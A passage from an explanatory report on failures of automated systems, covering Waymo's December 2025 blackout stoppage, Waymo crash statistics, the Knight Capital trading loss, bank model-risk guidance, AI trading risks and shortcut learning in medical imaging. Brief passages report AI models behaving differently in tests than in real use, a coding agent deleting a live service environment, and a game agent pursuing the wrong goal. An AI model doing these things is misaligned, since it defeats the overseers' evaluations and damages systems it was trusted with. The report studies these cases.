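The Quinn Emanuel report blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, and that the report contains almost nothing about dealings between the two. Neither report covered Cruise's safety engineering practices, so they explain the accident better than why nobody at Cruise had prevented it.

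### The blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

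The first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose far above normal, and cars began waiting at intersections for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Waymo (2026) gave this account to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that regulates paid robotaxi rides. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had at first refused to release the number of stalled cars.

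The filing lists 829 Waymo cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show how well the cars performed, because a ten-minute wait that ended with the car driving on may count as both a stop and a successful crossing.

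SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments, describes the effects on the street. The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire unit heading to a burning building. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

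The true number of incidents is probably higher, because city staff did not keep these records to evaluate robotaxis and had more urgent work than documenting incidents. The city also can't fully separate the harm caused by the cars from the harm caused by the blackout. Waymo told the commission that it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city reports at least four cases of first responders moving immobilised vehicles.

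### How a queue can stop a fleet

A remote team can keep up with requests until they exceed its capacity, and then delays grow quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars share a team that can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car sends one request an hour, the team receives about 13 a minute and nobody waits long. If a blackout makes each car send a request after every 15 minutes of driving, the team receives about 53 a minute, which is more than it can answer, and a queue forms.

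A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing. If $N$ is the number of cars, $T$ the driving time between requests and $\mu$ the number of requests the team can answer per minute, the number of stationary cars settles at

$$W = N - \mu T = 800 - 40 \times 15 = 200$$

and each car waits five minutes for an answer. When the cars were asking every 20 minutes, the team could just keep up. A modest increase in requests therefore leaves a quarter of the fleet standing in the road. This could explain how the real cars coped for several hours and then stalled together, although Waymo has not published the figures needed to check.

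Fleet size matters even more. With 1,600 cars and the same team, the formula gives 1,000 stationary cars and a wait of 25 minutes. Real conditions could be worse, because stationary cars hold up traffic and may trigger help requests from other cars. Waymo says it is revising its checks to match its current scale.

After the Cruise collision, Koopman advised letting a car wait briefly for remote help. That is sensible for one car that has just hit something, but it moves part of the risk from the car to the remote staff, who can help only so many cars at once.

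### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several parts of a system that were supposed to fail separately. Boeing used different kinds of parts in the 777's flight controls to avoid this. Waymo's cars all followed the same rule for dark signals, so the blackout triggered help requests from hundreds of them, and they all depended on the same remote team.

The backups had some of the same weaknesses. Emergency workers who find a stalled Waymo can call the company's hotline, but SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the surge in requests delayed answers on the hotline too. Waymo's own facilities had started losing power earlier in the afternoon. A Stanford CIS commentary noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a crew might have to move one car before freeing another. It suggested that this is hard to manage if the company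 treats each car as independent.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout appeared to expose an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. If so, the event provides little evidence about the reliability of learned models. A fire caused the power cut, so the event also involves AI that depends on an electricity network rather than AI that controls one.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now tell its cars that a region is blacked out, which reduces the number of requests. Both changes address the cause of this failure, but they may help less in an earthquake, when roads, buildings and phone networks could fail along with the lights.

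### Operating limits and the safety case

An automated vehicle's operating limits, or operational design domain, are the conditions in which it may drive itself, such as certain streets and types of weather. Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark traffic lights, so each car could have been within its limits while the fleet as a whole was in a situation nobody had prepared for.

A fleet needs its own limits, such as a maximum wait for remote help. If waits exceeded that maximum, the company would have to take cars off the road before they blocked traffic. In December, the suspension of service came about 55 minutes after the surge in requests, and the city received most of its reports after that, between 6 and 8 pm. The limit has to take effect early because cars already stuck in traffic can't easily return to a depot.

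The commission asked whether companies should have to publicly disclose changes to their operating limits. Waymo said no, because the DMV already publishes a description of each company's limits. San Francisco instead asked for emergency plans that companies must test with city agencies and update as their fleets grow. The queue example supports the city's request. A company that doubles its fleet on the same streets may make a mass stoppage much worse without changing where or when its cars are allowed to drive.

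A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires developers to make one. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. For Cruise's pullover maneuver, one smaller claim would have been that the car could detect a person underneath it before moving, and evidence from ordinary driving could not have supported that claim.

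For Waymo, an important claim in a safety case would have been that a car that requests help gets it promptly. Smaller outages had supported this claim, but only when the number of requests stayed within the team's capacity. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier emergency in the city, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. A good safety case would have treated those calls as evidence against the claim.

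The company usually writes the safety case itself and chooses which events to consider, which weakens it. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking the pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical". In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that, after the blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules needed to address, which is hard to reconcile with an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

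### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
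|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The biggest difference is at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with a predicted 93. The gap is smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with a predicted 169, possibly because a careful driver can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

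These differences are too large to be due to chance. The 95% figure rests on about three serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. With so few events, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or a reduction of 85% to 99% if the benchmark is exact. For crashes with any injury, the same calculation gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. The evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but the benchmark predicts only about two in the miles its cars drove there. Human drivers at the benchmark crash rate would have had a 15% chance of recording none.

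The choice of benchmark is a bigger source of uncertainty. Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the benchmark to compensate. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The adjusted rate for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the rate in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for about 500 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided, so the total depends heavily on that city's benchmark.

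Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US insurers' research institute, separately compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. For *Rise of the machines*, they read the descriptions of crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. To make the comparison fair, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. They ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often.

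These judgements were subjective, but Waymo's cars would be no better than human drivers only if the researchers had missed about two reportable crashes for every one they counted. The study still relies on Waymo for the number of miles, and it doesn't cover other robotaxi companies, most of which publish little or no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types. It can't show whether automated cars crash less often, but its results are consistent with Waymo's.

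The IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles, and only 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small (Carrier Management, 2026). Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different types of crashes and different periods. The IIHS also used human crash rates for the whole urban area, which would make Waymo look worse if its cars spent more time on difficult streets. It is clearer that Waymo has an advantage in San Francisco than how large that advantage is.

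Newer equipment explains little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. Some critics say the comparison is unfair because the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). On this view, the results mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles tested this by also comparing Waymo with recent human-driven cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars and 92% fewer than the general driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

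None of this settles whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. The comparison also leaves out freeways.

### A good average and a bad evening

Waymo's crash record is compatible with what happened during the blackout partly because the crash rate counts only collisions. It leaves out a car that stops and blocks an ambulance without hitting anybody. Koopman, quoted by Infobae, warns that safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down unusual events and embarrassing traffic jams.

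Even an average that included stoppages could hide a cluster of them, as with London's ambulance dispatch. Suppose 800 cars are each stuck for one-thousandth of the time. If they get stuck independently, usually no more than one or two are blocking a street at any moment, and the city can cope. If they all get stuck together, the average is the same, but all 800 are immobile for nearly nine hours a year. Those hours are also likely to come during an emergency, when clear streets matter most.

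A fleet's average record can also be misleading after a single crash. After the dragging, Cruise's chief executive justified keeping the fleet on the road by calling it an "extremely rare event" and citing the company's overall record. But all 950 recalled vehicles had the software defect that made one car pull over, and the fleet kept driving for another three weeks.

To judge the risk of another mass stoppage, a city would need to know when, where and for how long cars get stuck. Waymo sends the commission quarterly data on stoppages but claims the data is confidential. San Francisco says it therefore doesn't know how long the December stops lasted or which ones were near fire stations and hospitals.

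## Knight Capital and the validation of models in finance

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after its faulty trading software spent 45 minutes buying and selling shares that nobody had asked for. The software used no machine learning. US bank regulators had issued guidance on checking statistical models the year before, but it would not have covered this software. In 2026 they replaced that guidance with a version that leaves out generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and AI agents. Regulators also fear that similar AI models at many firms could sell at the same time and deepen a market crash, although they say firms do not yet use advanced AI in ways that would cause one.

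### Old code on one server

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the failure to Power Peg, a program that Knight Capital had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The firm accepted the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), without admitting or denying its findings.

Power Peg was part of a router, software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Power Peg counted the shares bought and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on again.

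In July 2012 Knight Capital wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. It was supposed to replace an old program called Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, so the setting still started Power Peg on that server. Nobody checked the installation, and the firm had no written procedure that required a check.

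From about 8:01 am, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Staff tried to find the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven working servers, a common response to a bad update, but the previous version contained Power Peg, which then started on those servers as well.

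Power Peg processed only 212 customer orders but turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight Capital ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the firm's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

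### A limit that could not stop anything

The SEC thought a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the failure. But some errors will get past any check, and Knight Capital had no effective way to limit the damage from such an error.

The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit was not connected to the software that sent orders, so trading continued after the account exceeded it. If exposure grows at a rate $r$ and it takes a time $t$ to stop trading, the firm is left with an exposure of

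$$E = rt$$

Knight Capital's final positions came to $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. An automatic cutoff that took one second to act would have left the firm with about $2.5 million of unwanted positions, while an employee who needed five minutes would have left it with about $740 million.

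Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened. But their monitoring screen did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The firm knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it already had them for certain strategies of one trading group.

Knight had also reviewed its controls, but the reviewers mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed the system involved but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

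Knight Capital later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. According to the SEC (2013), the case was the agency's first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

The missing cutoff matters for any fast automated system, even though the forgotten code is a poor guide to how learned models fail. A cutoff can stop bad orders before anyone knows whether they came from old code, a neural network or a typing mistake. This is especially useful for learned models, whose faults can be much harder to find than a missing file on a server. Knight Capital's staff could read their own code and still did not find the problem in time.

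### How banks are supposed to check a model

Validation is supposed to find errors before cutoffs are needed to limit the damage. For 15 years the main US guidance on it for banks was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. It defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. A formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default fits this definition. SR 11-7 did not cover Power Peg's share counter, because the counter estimated nothing and Knight Capital was a broker rather than a bank.

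The central principle of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which means that objective, informed people examine a model critically and can get it changed. They need the right incentives, competence and influence. An analyst whose bonus depends on launching the model lacks the right incentives. The officials who heard appeals in Idaho lacked competence and influence, as they thought the benefits formula was beyond their expertise and authority.

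Validation under SR 11-7 has three main parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** Reviewers examine whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense. They might have questioned Epic's use of antibiotics as an input to a model meant to warn doctors about sepsis.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** Staff check that the model still works as intended when customers, products or markets change.
- **Outcomes analysis:** Staff compare the model's estimates with what actually happened, using a period that played no part in building it.

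Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default. The bank expects 200 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} = 14$$

If borrowers defaulted independently, a result of 260 would be more than four standard deviations too high, which is strong evidence that the model is wrong. In a recession, however, many borrowers lose their jobs at once, so 260 defaults might reflect the recession rather than a flaw in the model. For the same reason, results from several good years in a row are weak evidence of how the model will perform in a recession. SR 11-7 warned that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times.

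### What changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but loosens several expectations:

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All banks the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
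| Definition of a model | Any method that fits the definition above | Only complex methods; excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
| Who validates | Generally staff who neither built nor use the model | Rigour matters more than how the bank organises the work, though challengers still need sufficient independence |
| How often | A review at least once a year | Depends on the model |
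| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

Ignoring the 2026 guidance is not in itself grounds for supervisors to criticize a bank, but they can act if its poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to a footnote, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide for themselves how to control them. The guidance still covers other kinds of machine learning, so it applies to a learned model that estimates the risk of a loan but not to an AI agent that can transfer a customer's money.

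There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently, because outcomes analysis needs an estimate that staff can compare with a result, and a chatbot's paragraph may not contain one. But independent challenge and ongoing monitoring would be just as useful for an agent, which could do more damage because it acts on its own output. The exclusion may be temporary, since KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

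### Credit scores and thin files

The regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Credit scores still fit the new definition of a model, so the general principles apply to them, at least at large banks.

Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores are noisier for people with thin credit files, which contain little history of borrowing and repayment. This noise makes the scores less reliable for predicting whether a particular person will repay.

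Noise can produce unequal treatment even when a lender applies the same rule to everyone. Imagine two groups of applicants, one with thick files and one with thin files. In both groups, half the people are reliable and have a 2% chance of default, while the other half are risky and have a 20% chance. A score labels each person "good" or "bad". It is right for 90% of people with thick files but only 70% of people with thin ones. Among those labelled "good", the default rates are

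$$\text{thick files: } 0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%$$

$$\text{thin files: } 0.7 \times 2\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 7.4\%$$

If the lender refuses anyone whose expected default rate is above 5%, then 90% of the reliable people with thick files get a loan and none of the reliable people with thin files do. The two groups are equally creditworthy, and the lender's estimates of 3.8% and 7.4% are both correct. A validation team that only compared predicted and actual defaults would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, it would also have to check how well the score separates reliable from risky applicants within each group.

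A fairness scholar would object that reliable people are refused credit because others with similar files are hard to assess, and a reliability engineer that the measurement is too noisy to support the decision. Both would want better information about people with thin files, such as records of rent payments. Changing the model without adding information may not help much. Relaxing the cutoff for this group would help its reliable members, but the lender would have to accept more defaults or charge higher interest.

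The problem can also perpetuate itself, because someone who is refused a loan cannot build a record of repaying it, and the lender never finds out whether the refusal was a mistake. Amsterdam's records of past welfare investigations had a similar gap. But noise explains only part of unequal lending. A lender can also discriminate deliberately, and some groups may have less money to repay loans.

### Opaque models and shared suppliers

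Machine learning makes conceptual soundness harder to judge because even a model's developers may not be able to explain why it gives a certain answer. The 2026 guidance says that, for some models, it may be more practical to use interpretation tools or compare the model with others than to evaluate its theory. But comparison is weak evidence if both models learned from the same data, because they may share the same mistakes. A bank that buys its model may not receive the code or data, although the guidance still calls for the model to be validated.

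Shared suppliers also create a risk of common-cause failure, as with the Waymo cars that all followed the same rule at dark traffic lights. Suppose 100 investment funds use AI models, each of which has a 10% chance of selling heavily on a piece of bad news. If the models react independently, about ten funds will sell, and the chance that 40 or more do so is less than one in 100 trillion. Now suppose that only five suppliers serve the 100 funds, with 20 funds each, and that every copy of a supplier's model reacts in the same way. The average is still ten funds, but 40 or more will sell whenever at least two of the five models do. The probability of that is

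$$1 - 0.9^5 - 5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.08$$

or about one in 12.

Selling also lowers prices, which can trigger more selling. If every 1% fall causes the models to sell enough to push prices down by a further $b$%, an initial fall of $s$ grows to

$$s(1 + b + b^2 + \dots) = \frac{s}{1-b}$$

as long as $b$ is less than 1. An initial fall of 2% becomes 4% if $b$ is 0.5 and 20% if $b$ is 0.9. If $b$ is 1 or more, prices keep falling until other investors step in or trading stops. The more funds react alike, the larger $b$ is likely to be.

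This can happen without any model malfunctioning, since each fund may have a good reason to sell. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, made a similar point in November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A bank therefore cannot rule out a collective failure by validating its own models, however carefully.

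British law could help with shared suppliers. It lets the Treasury designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability, which brings its services to banks under the oversight of financial regulators. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and financial regulators, asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury had not designated any company when the Bank of England replied in April. Designation would address the risk of a supplier's service breaking down, but it would do less about models that keep running and all give the same bad advice.

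### Documented losses and feared crashes

Knight Capital's loss is well documented, but the firm bore most of the cost, and the cause was ordinary software. A crash caused by AI models that trade alike has so far only been predicted. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote that the evidence suggested firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the whole system. She expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly.

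By October 2026 many firms were using AI agents, but few gave them much freedom. Business Quarter reports these results from a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct:

| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms that answered the full survey |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To act within defined restrictions | 46% |
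| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row, and the figures do not show how much money the agents control. A firm whose agent orders office supplies counts the same as one whose agent trades bonds. In November the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited.

Warnings about AI and financial stability often concern risks other than unreliable models. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) describes the Bank of England's half-yearly assessment from July, which focused on cyberattacks and the possibility that investors have overpaid for shares in AI companies. Overpriced shares can collapse even if AI products work perfectly. The Bank also judged that Britain's banking system remained resilient.

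Regulators have reasons to prepare before a loss occurs. Breeden said in June that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that people could not realistically oversee everything agents do. Knight Capital's router made about 1,500 trades a second, far too many for anyone to approve each one. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, has published 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, including testing and incident management. Knight Capital had no procedures to guide its staff through a serious incident.

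### Stress tests for AI

A stress test estimates how financial firms would cope with a hypothetical crisis, such as a deep recession. The Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run stress tests specifically for AI, and accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach. The Treasury and both regulators rejected that description and replied that existing rules already apply to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026).

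The disagreement over stress tests is narrower than this exchange suggests. Breeden agreed that they are valuable and said the Bank was already analysing AI scenarios and working to include them in tests of cyber and operational risks, but she did not commit to a separate AI stress test. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said that AI-caused turmoil was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, and another who said that the Bank had made no decision.

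A system-wide exercise suits this risk better than separate tests of each bank because the danger comes from how firms react to one another. The current exercise, due to end in 2027, examines private markets. Its scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but it does not test the use of AI for trading.

Testing AI traders is difficult because their orders change the prices that other traders respond to. A firm can test its model on prices from a past crash, but those prices will not move when the model sells. The Bank is therefore working on Project Logos with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The project has AI agents manage investments in a simulated market so that researchers can study when the agents start to behave alike.

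The Bank is also considering whether regulators need circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. Cutoffs at individual firms may not be enough, and could even make a crash worse. Knight Capital's withdrawal would have helped other investors because its orders were distorting prices, but if many firms' models switch off at once, the remaining sellers may find no buyers. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports a related warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, that AI agents could threaten the supply of liquidity, the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much. A market-wide halt would stop buyers and sellers together, though it would also trap people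 who urgently need cash.

Simulations could help regulators choose between these measures, but only if the simulated agents behave like real ones. Breeden herself pointed to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. Stable behavior by agents in a simulated crash is therefore only weak evidence that real agents would behave the same way.

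## Systems that learn the wrong cue or the wrong goal

A learned model can pass its tests by relying on a cue that accompanies the right answer, then fail when the cue and the answer no longer occur together. X-ray models have used the hospital as a clue to the disease, and a video-game agent trained to collect a coin ran past it to the end of the level. Coding agents can also fail this way, unlike hand-written rules such as those in Michigan and at Knight Capital. But when a coding agent reportedly deleted the environment of a live Amazon service in December 2025, the clearest cause was that it had too much access.

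### How the hospital became a sign of pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a model that detects pneumonia at one hospital would do so at another. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and an Indiana University patient care network. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on images from other patients. They kept the Indiana images entirely for external validation. The networks achieved these AUCs:

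| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The bottom row is puzzling because the network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the combined test but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two halves of that test.

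The explanation is that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. In the combined test, about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Imagine a rule that rates every Mount Sinai patient as high risk and every NIH patient as low risk. The AUC of a two-group rule like this is the average of the two shares it gets right:

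$$\text{AUC} = \frac{0.92 + 0.80}{2} = 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for a rule that rates patients only by their hospital, using no information about their lungs. The rule is useless within a single hospital because every patient there gets the same rating.

A network can follow this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. A separate network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one set of images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked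 through the images by hand.

To check whether the networks exploited such differences, Zech and colleagues built five artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of every group overall, but they varied how the cases divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
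| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but its performance on X-rays from Indiana did not improve. It appeared to get worse there, though this is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

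Using the hospital as a clue is sometimes reasonable. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so a doctor there would be right to expect more pneumonia. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, which raised the recorded rate further. The clue becomes harmful when the model moves to a hospital where the clue no longer holds, or when a buyer takes the 0.931 score as a measure of how well the model detects pneumonia from the lungs themselves.

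External validation can miss a misleading cue that is present at every test site. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A model that detects tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Epic's original sepsis model similarly depended on treatment that had already begun.

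The 2018 networks shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, which discards detail that a radiologist would use, so their scores are weak evidence of how current products perform. But the effect of mixing hospitals with different disease rates applies to any model that can tell the hospitals apart.

### Models with equal scores

In the combined X-ray data, the wrong cue raised the test score, so training favoured it. Sometimes a model that uses the right cue would score just as well, so training does not favour either cue. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source.

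Suppose that $x_1$ measures a shadow on the lung, $x_2$ measures a mark on the film, and the two are always equal in the training data. The right answer is $x_1$. Consider every model of the form

$$\hat{y} = w x_1 + (1-w) x_2$$

Whatever the value of $w$, the model makes no errors in training, and none in a test on similar data. At a hospital where the shadow and the mark differ, its error is

$$\hat{y} - x_1 = (1-w)(x_2 - x_1)$$

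which is zero if $w = 1$ and as large as the whole difference if $w = 0$. Something arbitrary determines $w$, such as the random numbers that set the model's starting point.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect by training 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that generates those starting values. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones, so a buyer could not have used the standard test to pick a robust copy. A larger model first trained on 300 million images was more accurate on the pixelated photographs, but its copies still varied about eight times as much on those as on ordinary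 ones.

The researchers found a similar pattern in medicine. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, using photographs from four types of camera, and tested them on a fifth type. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but they calculated that this much extra variation was unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.007$). Two of the copies gave similarly accurate probabilities for the familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera.

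Underspecification can also affect fairness. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions, trained with different random seeds, had similar overall accuracy but varied more in their accuracy on particular skin types. For one type that made up a fifth of the test images, the variation was larger than chance would easily explain ($p = 0.03$), although the researchers treat this result as exploratory. If it holds up, a company could ship a model that fails one group of patients more often just because of its seed.

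Language models show the effect too. Across 100 copies of a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the copies differed substantially in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

Validation therefore applies to one trained model rather than to the procedure that produced it. If a supplier retrains a hospital's software on the same data and gets the same overall score, the new version may still behave differently, and the hospital's earlier tests may no longer apply.

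### The agent that ran past the coin

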